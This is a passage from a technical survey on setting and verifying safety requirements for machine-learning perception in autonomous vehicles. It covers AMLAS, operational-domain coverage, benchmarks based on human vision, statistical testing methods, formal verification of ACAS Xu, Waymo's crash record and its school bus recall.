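Web pages are probably harder to categorise than pedestrians, so the 19% figure should not be applied to driving data. But even a few wrong labels matter when a requirement is strict. Suppose 1% of the "pedestrians" in a test set are really signposts. A perfect detector would appear to miss them all, score 99% and fail a requirement of 99.2%. Missing labels are more dangerous. If labellers overlook distant people in poor light, and the model does too, the test does not count those misses.

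Experts disagree as well. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues in which three retinal specialists labelled eye images. When the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication, the model's errors fell by 30%. A requirement on error rates should therefore state who decides the correct answer and how they resolve disagreements.

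### Performance and robustness in AMLAS

AMLAS, the York method for building a safety case for an ML component, has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. Hawkins and colleagues use "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly want from the component and the explicit requirements developers work from. The requirements stage is meant to close that gap, using experts or simulations to check that the system would be safe if the component met its requirements.

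AMLAS calls for at least two kinds of requirement. Performance requirements set measurable thresholds, such as a maximum position error. Robustness requirements cover inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, for instance because a road has flooded or a sensor has failed.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply this to the stop-sign detector from the first section. The component must detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They replace all three with one performance requirement for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, which the team varies by lowering the confidence needed to report a sign. Mean average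 precision is the mean of these averages over the types of object.

That threshold doesn't guarantee the 95%. Suppose a model finds 90% of the signs with no false alarms but always misses the other 10%. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, yet it misses twice as many signs as the component is allowed to miss. Paterson and colleagues require a justification that the threshold satisfies all three component requirements, but this example shows that 0.90 alone can't be justified that way.

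Their robustness requirement is that the model must maintain the same score across these conditions:

| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

The table allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The requirement doesn't specify whether the model must score 0.90 in each combination, at each setting of each feature, or only on average. If only the average counts, good results in clear weather could offset failures in fog. "High" fog also needs a measurable definition, such as visibility in metres, so that testers can agree on whether they have tested it.

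### Slices of the operational design domain

Three of the AMLAS researchers later worked with Shahbeigi and colleagues on the lane-centring study, which deliberately departs from AMLAS on robustness requirements. The team attaches each performance requirement to one or more partial operational domains (PODs), which are subsets of the operational design domain, instead of writing separate robustness requirements. The model is robust if it meets its performance requirements in every POD and the PODs together cover the whole domain.

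A team starts with one POD, such as a highway in sunshine, and changes one attribute at a time, for example from sun to rain. It keeps adding PODs until they cover every condition that affects the model. For a lane detector, road surface quality matters but air temperature may not. Engineers record the attributes they leave out so that a reviewer can challenge their choice.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) combines PODs with situation coverage, which measures how many of the relevant situations a set of tests or requirements includes. Engineers choose the factors that matter, give each a few possible states and list the combinations in a grid. The position paper does this for faults and disturbances in a car's camera. Each row of the grid becomes a POD. The paper then adds "under all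 conditions defined in" and the list of PODs to a requirement to identify pedestrians 50 metres from a crossing.

| Group of camera factors | Example | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the car | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

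The five groups have 252 combinations in total, which a team could plausibly test. But each grid covers only one group, so none combines a scratched lens with low light. Combining all five groups would give about 81 million situations. The researchers remove combinations that contradict known dependencies, but this reduces only the usage grid, from 144 to 108. Strictly applying all three dependencies listed for the usage group would leave 70. The researchers acknowledge that they still need a way to prioritise the most critical PODs.

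They also exclude factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because these don't change how an image looks. A system that counts detections over successive frames would need a separate requirement for them, since a dropped frame can't contain a detection.

The position paper doesn't test a model, but earlier experiments tested whether situation coverage helps to find faults. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), Heather Hawkins and Rob Alexander planted seven faults in a simple simulated car and compared a guided test method with a random one, giving both the same computing time. The guided method generated 20,000 candidate road maps and simulated only those that would fill a new cell of the grid. It covered about 80% of the situations, compared with 36% for the random method, but was only very slightly better at finding the faults. In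 *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (2023), Proma and Alexander found no advantage for the systematic method in a simulated road intersection with varied environmental conditions.

These results weaken the case for situation coverage as a way to find faults. Planted faults may show up in many situations, which would make them easy to find with random tests, but a model's weaknesses may be confined to a few. Neither experiment settles whether this is so. For requirements, the grid has the more modest use of showing which conditions nobody has tested. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, 2025) goes further and uses test data to estimate how likely a vehicle is to move from one situation to another. Software then calculates the probability of unsafe behaviour, which helps to identify the high-risk situations.

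### Human vision as a benchmark

A robustness requirement also has to specify how much fog, blur or noise the model must tolerate. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base this limit on human vision, so a change to an image shouldn't affect the model's answers if it doesn't affect people's.

They first needed a common scale, because adding frost and reducing contrast have different settings. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of image quality that follows human opinion closely. An altered image that looks as good as the original scores 1, and a degraded one scores less. The amount of visual change is:

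> Δv = 1 − VIF

It counts as zero if people can't see the change or if the change improves the image.

About 2,000 people recruited online then looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. Five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers. No participant saw two versions of the same image. For each kind of change, the researchers used a statistical test to find the point at which people's performance dropped significantly.

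| Change to the image | Largest Δv at which people stay as accurate | Largest Δv at which they keep giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Each limit becomes a requirement. For frost, a model's accuracy on altered images with a Δv of up to 0.84 must be at least as high as on the originals. The second column gives a requirement that can be tested without correct labels, because a tester only compares the model's answers before and after the change.

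Hu and colleagues evaluated 13 image classifiers and found reliability gaps that existing methods had not detected. For example, ResNet50, a widely used network, failed both requirements for Gaussian noise. Its estimated accuracy fell by only 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61 points. A model passes only if the test shows with 95% confidence that its accuracy has not fallen, and the upper limit on ResNet50's drop was 1.5 points. The evidence therefore could not rule out that noise made ResNet50 worse, but it did not establish that it had.

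Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense for safety, but the rule is too strict as written. A model whose accuracy didn't change would fail 95% of the time, however many images the team used. A practical version would allow a small drop, which the team would have to justify.

In another respect, the requirement is too lenient because it compares a model with its own performance on clear images. A poor model passes if it stays equally poor. In one of the paper's examples, a model with 33% accuracy both before and after a change in brightness meets the requirement. A team therefore also needs an absolute threshold.

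The human limits depend on the images. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on one dataset and 0.61 on another with much lower resolution, so a team can't reuse these limits for a different camera without checking. Drivers have longer than the participants' 200 milliseconds and can see movement, so they may cope with worse images. Where people fail, as in dense fog, the benchmark sets no requirement, even though a car may still meet pedestrians there.

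### Requirements for the data

The training data largely determine what a model learns, so AMLAS treats them as something to specify and requires developers to consider four properties. The examples in the table come from Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign detector.

| Property | Meaning | Requirement | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the intended use | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removes foreign signs, because the images come from Germany |
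| Completeness | The data cover the conditions in the robustness requirement | Samples exist for each viable combination of conditions | Adds synthetic images of heavy rain |
| Accuracy | Labels and measurements are correct | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trains the labellers and checks random samples |
| Balance | Each class has enough samples | Every type of road sign has an equal number | Merges rare wildlife signs into one class and discards surplus speed limit signs |

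Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. Another relevance requirement asks for images "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's camera, which two engineers could interpret differently. In the example, the team used a different camera and argued that it was comparable. Equal numbers are easy to check but have little to do with risk, since missing a stop sign is usually more dangerous than missing a warning about deer.

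If a detector must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, someone has to decide which part of the body marks that position. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the point closest to the road. If the labels marked the middle of the body instead, a person leaning into the road could appear to be outside it.

Balance in a dataset concerns groups of people as well as classes. Hawkins and colleagues cite DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose training data were 93.6% male. On test data with the same mix, a model could be wrong about every woman and still be 93.6% accurate.

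The National Academies committee recommends that developers look for relevant variations both by analysing collected data and by working out from the operational domain what the data should contain. Analysing the data can't reveal a condition that nobody has recorded, while developers working from the domain will miss any condition they don't think of.

The open questions that Paterson and colleagues list about AMLAS include how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties in terms of safety. AMLAS gives a team a thorough list of what to specify, but it doesn't show that data meeting those specifications will produce a safe model.

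### SMIRK as a worked example

SMIRK, the simulated braking system from the first section, is one of the most complete public applications of AMLAS. Its developers released the software, the data and a safety case built on AMLAS's 34 documents and other artefacts. They set these limits for pedestrians on or near the road when the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds:

| Quantity | Limit | Range |
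|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | 93% | 80 m |
| Miss rate | At most 7% | 50 m |
| False positives per image | At most 0.1% | 80 m |
| Sequences of five images with no more than one miss | 99% | 80 m |
| Position error | At most 50 cm | 80 m |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second | |

The developers checked the four-second limit against braking distances. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which is within the 80-metre range.

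The 93% figure was not derived this way. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* explains that the developers largely reused requirements from the crossing detector in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, which made it possible to compare the two systems. That is a good reason to reuse them in research, but it doesn't show that a 7% miss rate is safe on a country road.

The rule about sequences is stricter than the 7% limit on the miss rate. If a detector missed 7% of pedestrians at every distance, and the misses were independent, 4.2% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, while the rule allows only 1%. The detector would need a miss rate of about 3.3% or lower to comply. If it missed some pedestrians in all five images, this could happen in only 1% of sequences. The rule therefore limits clustered misses, which the 7% limit alone does not.

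The developers held two formal inspections, one of the system requirements and one of the data specification. Reviewers first worked alone, then compared their findings. The developers used the overlap to estimate how much work remained, since few other problems are likely to be left if independent reviewers mostly find the same ones.

The data are weakest on ghost braking. The developers concluded that using simulated data particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, meaning images without a pedestrian. A simulator shows only the objects that someone has modelled, so it leaves out many things on real roads that might look like a person. Only 100 of the 5,028 scenarios contained objects other than pedestrians.

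Other applications of AMLAS had trouble at different stages. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments were unsafe before they could write requirements for a system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. Using a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer in practice revealed a new hazard. The model correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, which would still count as a success when calculating recall.

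### Justifying a target from the task

Berry (2022), whose work Shahbeigi and Hawkins summarise, argues that recall alone doesn't determine whether a component is safe. The safety implications of a given recall or precision depend on the task and context. A target such as 93% therefore needs a justification based on the task.

A hypothetical comparison of two pedestrian detectors shows why. As in the earlier example, recovery fails after one in ten misses, and three in ten collisions cause a severe injury. One in 10,000 cases of ghost braking causes a severe injury. The car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once in 1,000 hours on country roads and once in ten hours in a city.

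| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 7% | 3% |
| Ghost braking | Once in 1,000 hours | Once in 20 hours |
| Severe injuries per hour, country roads | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Severe injuries per hour, city | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Detector B has higher recall than detector A both in the city and on country roads, but it is safer only in the city. On country roads, B's extra ghost braking causes about four times as many severe injuries as its lower miss rate prevents. A team that wrote "recall of at least 95%" without considering the task would choose B for both.

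The calculation provides the justification that Berry asks for, but the estimates of exposure and severity it needs may be poor. It also treats every pedestrian as equally easy to detect.

### Subgroups behind an average

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) reports experiments on a small general-purpose detector, YOLOv5s, in which researchers varied one aspect of the scene at a time. The detector was unreliable even in the baseline tests. It also failed systematically on children, failed at short distances, missed people when brightness varied and did worse in fog. The model is old and its developers did not train it specifically for driving, so newer detectors may do better. But the experiments show that a single average could hide failures on particular groups of people or in particular conditions.

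Suppose 5% of pedestrians are children, and a detector misses 40% of them but only 5% of adults. Its overall miss rate is 6.75%, which meets SMIRK's 7% limit. A separate limit for children would reveal their high miss rate.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations and give the component a separate probabilistic guarantee in each. They update these guarantees with data from operation and combine them with estimates of how often each situation occurs. In its simplest form, the combination is:

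> P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure in that situation)

This weighting matters because verification data often don't reflect normal use. Paterson and colleagues want the data to include additional difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. Overall recall on such a set could be far lower than on the road. By calculating recall for each situation and then weighting the results, a team can test hard cases thoroughly without distorting the overall figure.

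The weighted total is still an average, so if children are rare in the operational design domain, failures to detect them hardly affect it. A team should therefore set a limit on the total to meet the failure budget, and a separate limit for a rare group to protect that group.

Teams can't set a limit for every subgroup, and they may choose the subgroups that are easiest to measure. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), which demonstrates a method for testing driving perception, researchers asked GPT-5.5 to suggest safety-relevant subsets of the data, then manually kept only those they could identify from image statistics and a detector's outputs. They dropped the subset of people interacting with crosswalks because these signals could not identify such scenes reliably. Using a detector's outputs to define subsets also means that a pedestrian the detector misses may never enter the subset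 meant to test for misses. People need to label images of dangerous situations like these independently of any model.

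## Showing that a probability requirement is met

Testers can count failures once people have labelled the test data. The amount of testing a team needs depends on the failure probability it wants to rule out and on the assumptions it can justify before testing.

### How much failure-free testing is enough

Suppose a component fails in each encounter with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the test has to be so long that a component exactly at the limit would survive it at most 5% of the time:

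> (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The aircraft sign detector may miss at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the signs it encounters, and showing that it meets this requirement takes about 15,000 encounters without a miss. At two signs per flight, that is 7,500 flights. The 26,393 images that Pai calculates can't replace these encounters, because testing on images limits the miss rate per image rather than per encounter. For a rate over time, the rule gives a number of hours. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, as in the lane-centring study, takes about 300 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have to drive day and night for 34 years to accumulate them.

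Components that meet the requirement often fail such a test. One with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 15,000 encounters without a miss. A team can allow a few misses if it makes the test longer.

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a component with half the permitted miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% |
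| 3 | 38,800 | 46% |

The team has to choose a row before the test starts. If it could repeat the failure-free test until the component passed, a component exactly at the limit would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

The encounters also have to be independent. Suppose the 15,000 encounters come from aircraft passing the same 50 signs 300 times each, and the detector either always finds a given sign or never does. The test then contains only 50 independent trials. If the detector misses none of the signs, the team can conclude only that it misses fewer than 6% of signs in general. If the requirement applies separately to ten combinations of weather and light, each combination needs its own 15,000 encounters.

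### The classic limits

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini asked how far a failure-free record supports a prediction. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and observes t hours without a failure should put the chance of another s hours without one at:

> t / (t + s)

After a period of operation without failure, the probability of an equally long period without failure is 50%. The Airbus A320 family's 10⁸ hours without a catastrophic software failure would therefore, taken alone, justify only a 50% probability of another 10⁸ hours without one.

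Butler and Finelli calculated that establishing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes a billion hours of testing. In 1993 they also examined two apparent shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find faults, but they still need an infeasible amount of testing to establish such low failure rates. Redundant programs help enough only if they fail independently, and checking independence at that level would take just as long.

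In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 mph. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if that rate was close to the human rate.

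These limits apply when testers rely only on the test results. Testers with other knowledge can use fewer tests, but any error in that knowledge will also affect the result.

### Starting with some confidence

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. With conservative Bayesian inference, engineers can state less, for example only that they are 90% confident the failure probability is at most a tenth of the limit. They then use the most pessimistic set of starting probabilities that fits this statement.

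Let θ be the initial confidence that the failure probability is at most ε. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that it is at most p is no lower than:

> θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the sign detector, p is 2 × 10⁻⁴, and ε could be 2 × 10⁻⁵. If θ is 0.9, the team reaches 95% confidence after about 4,200 encounters, compared with 15,000 under the simple rule. If θ is 0.5, the team needs about 16,400.

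The saving therefore depends on justifying the 90%, and careful development supports such a figure less well for a neural network than for conventional software. A single failure also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the most pessimistic assumption is then that no component in the good group ever fails, which means the failed component can't belong to that group. Engineers can avoid this by also stating a minimum failure rate, which is easy to defend for an ML component because nobody expects it to be perfect.

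### Weighting tests by expected use

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. In 2023, Yi Dong and colleagues based a reliability model for classifiers on such a profile. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate how often inputs fall into each cell and what share of them the classifier gets wrong. To estimate that share, they start from a labelled example and check how the classifier responds to similar inputs. They multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

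The invented figures below describe a detector that meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, with the cells merged into three groups.

| Conditions | Share of use | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Difficult | 9% | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Very difficult | 1% | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | | | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

If very difficult conditions made up 2% of use instead of 1%, the total would exceed the limit, so the operational profile needs evidence as much as the model does. Dong and colleagues also have to assume that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer, which is plausible for very small cells. But camera images have so many pixels that nobody could examine every small cell. The researchers therefore first compress the images into a few numbers, so the result also depends on how well the compression keeps similar scenes together. They tried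 the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and real ground robots.

### Allowing for doubtful evidence

A count of failures doesn't reflect any doubt about whether the test data are right. Burton, Herd and Zacchi addressed this in 2024 by using subjective logic to evaluate numerical ML requirements. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are:

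> belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

After 15,000 successes and no failures, uncertainty is only 0.00013. If the team has only 90% trust in the test data, perhaps because the images come from a simulator, it multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.9 and adds the remainder to uncertainty, which rises to 0.1. With no reason to favor success or failure, the team splits the uncertainty equally between them. The expected failure probability is then about 5%, or 250 times the limit.

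That 5% comes almost entirely from the equal split, so it isn't a realistic estimate of how often the detector fails. But the calculation does show that the team should next gather evidence that the simulator matches real airports. That evidence would change the result, while more tests in the same simulator would hardly affect it.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods adjust a model's output to meet a stated error limit. For the sign detector, a team could lower the confidence needed to report a sign until the detector misses very few signs in n labelled encounters that it has not trained on. One version, conformal risk control, accepts a setting if:

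> (misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected miss probability in the next encounter is then at most α. For α = 2 × 10⁻⁴, the team needs at least 4,999 encounters, with no misses.

This is a third of the 15,000 because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of encounters the team might have collected, while the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence about the particular detector that passed. The guarantee also requires new encounters to come from the same source as the calibration data, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

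### Making rare events common in simulation

Simulators can generate dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. To avoid overestimating the risk, engineers then give each result a weight, a technique called importance sampling:

> estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ 1(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

P(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic, Q(x) is its probability in the simulation, and 1(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose a car crashes in one situation in a million. Estimating that rate to within 20% with 95% confidence would take about 96 million ordinary simulations. If the engineers could choose situations so that the car crashed in a tenth of them, and each crash had the same weight P(x)/Q(x), 864 would be enough.

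Real savings are smaller, because nobody knows in advance exactly which situations cause crashes. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained the simulated traffic to create dangerous encounters, and reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The method assumes that the simulator's traffic, physics and sensor images are realistic. It also assumes that the simulation includes every important way of crashing, because the estimate doesn't count crashes in situations that the engineers leave out.

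Several of the same researchers have since used simulation and a test track together to assess Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). It crashed once every 332 miles (3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile), about 1,000 times the average human rate. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested, and the tests revealed previously unknown unsafe scenarios. Approving a system that crashes once in a million miles would require much greater trust in the simulator than rejecting one this far from human performance.

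### Proving properties of ACAS Xu

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a network's output satisfies a rule for every input in a stated range. The best-known example is a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which could be replaced by 45 small networks totalling less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers as input (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

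In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, a tool for checking properties of these networks. One such property is that the network must not advise that the situation is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Each network has 300 hidden units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones unchanged. Once the set of active units is fixed, the network becomes a linear formula that a solver can check exactly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of activity, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting the problem into cases only when necessary. It proved many of the properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on some.

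A proof covers untested inputs and can greatly reduce the testing still needed. Suppose a proof rules out failures in 99% of the encounters expected in use. To keep the overall failure probability within 2 × 10⁻⁴, the component may fail in up to 2% of the remaining encounters, and 150 failure-free tests drawn from these would show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. The team would still need good evidence that the proof covers 99% of expected encounters.

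Pedestrian detectors can't benefit in the same way, because nobody can write down which images contain a pedestrian. Verification tools can prove a narrower property, that the answer for one image stays the same even if every pixel changes slightly. Such a proof doesn't cover a different pedestrian, or the same one in fog. Even for ACAS Xu, a proof that each piece of advice follows the rules doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on the sensors, the pilots and the sequence of advice.

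### When conditions or the model change

A statistical result applies only to the conditions in which the team collected the data. Suppose 750 of the 15,000 failure-free encounters, or 5%, took place at night. From these, the team can conclude only that the failure probability at night is at most 0.4%. If the aircraft is then scheduled so that 40% of its encounters are at night, night-time failures alone could occur in up to 0.16% of all encounters, eight times the limit. The detector may be much better than that, but the team can no longer use the old test to show that it meets the requirement.

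Unfamiliar conditions are worse, because they have no test results to reweight. If 1% of encounters involve something absent from the tests, such as a new sign design, and the component fails in 10% of them, these failures add 10⁻³ to the failure probability, which is five times the whole budget. After deployment, teams therefore need to monitor how often each condition occurs as well as how often the component fails.

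Retraining creates a different problem, because it produces a new function that can fail on inputs the old one handled correctly. Two versions with equal recall may miss different pedestrians. A team that discards all its earlier evidence would have to repeat the full test after every update, but it can keep some of it by comparing the versions. If the new version fails in an encounter, either the old version failed there too or the two gave different results. Therefore:

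> P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the versions differ)

Measuring the last term requires no labelled data, so the team can run both versions on large amounts of ordinary driving. Showing that they differ in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 encounters without a difference. This works for small updates, but after a major retraining the versions will differ far more often, and people will have to examine the differences. The comparison also covers only the component. In the earlier simulation of a car with a safety monitor, retraining improved the driving network but reduced the share of its mistakes that the monitor could handle.

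Software can help teams keep track of which evidence still exists. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) presents VNVSPEC, a tool that links each requirement to its tests and compares reports between software versions. The tool flags any test result that disappears after an update and treats a requirement without a linked test as inconclusive. The researchers applied it to its own 36 requirements, which 449 tests verify. Engineers still have to decide whether an old driving test applies to a new model.

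### Learning from gradual deployment

Operators of driverless cars usually start with a small fleet and expand it as its operating record grows. Popov and colleagues cite Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and consider it inevitable. They also propose using conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk, since the initial safety claims have a real chance of being wrong.

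Prior confidence in a system greatly reduces its estimated accident risk. If engineers start with no opinion about the system's safety, t hours without an accident leave a 50% chance of one in the next t hours. If they start 90% confident that the system will never cause an accident, the same record leaves at most a 2.6% chance. An ML component always has some chance of failing, so engineers would have to add a residual accident rate to that figure. They would also have to reconsider the calculation whenever the fleet enters a new city or receives new software.

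### The crash record of driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest published record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and the intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

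| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |

The rows overlap, since one crash can count in all three. Even the upper limit for serious crashes is only about 15% of the human benchmark, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for all injuries is also stable over time. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that found an 80% reduction.

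Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. The record is also far too short to establish a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. At an assumed average speed of 25 mph, the upper limit for serious crashes is 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 80 times that rate.

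The comparison depends on how Waymo builds the human benchmark. Many human drivers don't report their crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It doesn't do this for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its advantage there look smaller than it is. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million miles that tested whether newer cars explain the gap. In that study, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

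The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million miles. The first figure is based on 64 crashes, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 59% to 75%. The researchers also had to judge from the reports which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

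IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo's results are therefore evidence only about Waymo's own cars.

The reductions also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 96%. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of 48%. These include cases in which another driver ran into a Waymo car. To find out whether unnecessary braking contributed, a team would have to examine the individual crashes.

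Waymo combines results from many releases, which is the main weakness of this evidence for a requirement on a particular software version. Suppose one release was as dangerous as the average human driver and drove five million miles before the company replaced it. It would cause about one serious crash, raising the total from three to four, and the combined rate would still look excellent. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to approve each release and uses the crash record to check that process afterwards.

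### The school bus recall

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens not to injure anyone. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and remain stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A test that checked only whether the cars stopped would have missed the problem. The report also describes features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, and these may have conflicted with the requirement to remain stopped.

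*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. Miles driven with earlier software could not show that these releases handled school buses correctly. Waymo updated its cars by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the updated cars performed better than human drivers around school buses. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made updates to fix the problem. Waymo notified NHTSA of the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The NTSB is investigating another incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026, and similar ones.

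On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March.

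That reply is hard to assess without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. Schools close for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation. A checkable requirement would count encounters:

> When a school bus is showing its stop signals, the car shall stop and remain stopped until the bus withdraws them, in at least 999 of every 1,000 encounters.

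The limit of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. Showing with 95% confidence that a new release meets this limit would take about 3,000 encounters with no violations, or about 10,500 with five. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company could count these encounters separately for each release.

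## What AI-specific standards and regulators now require

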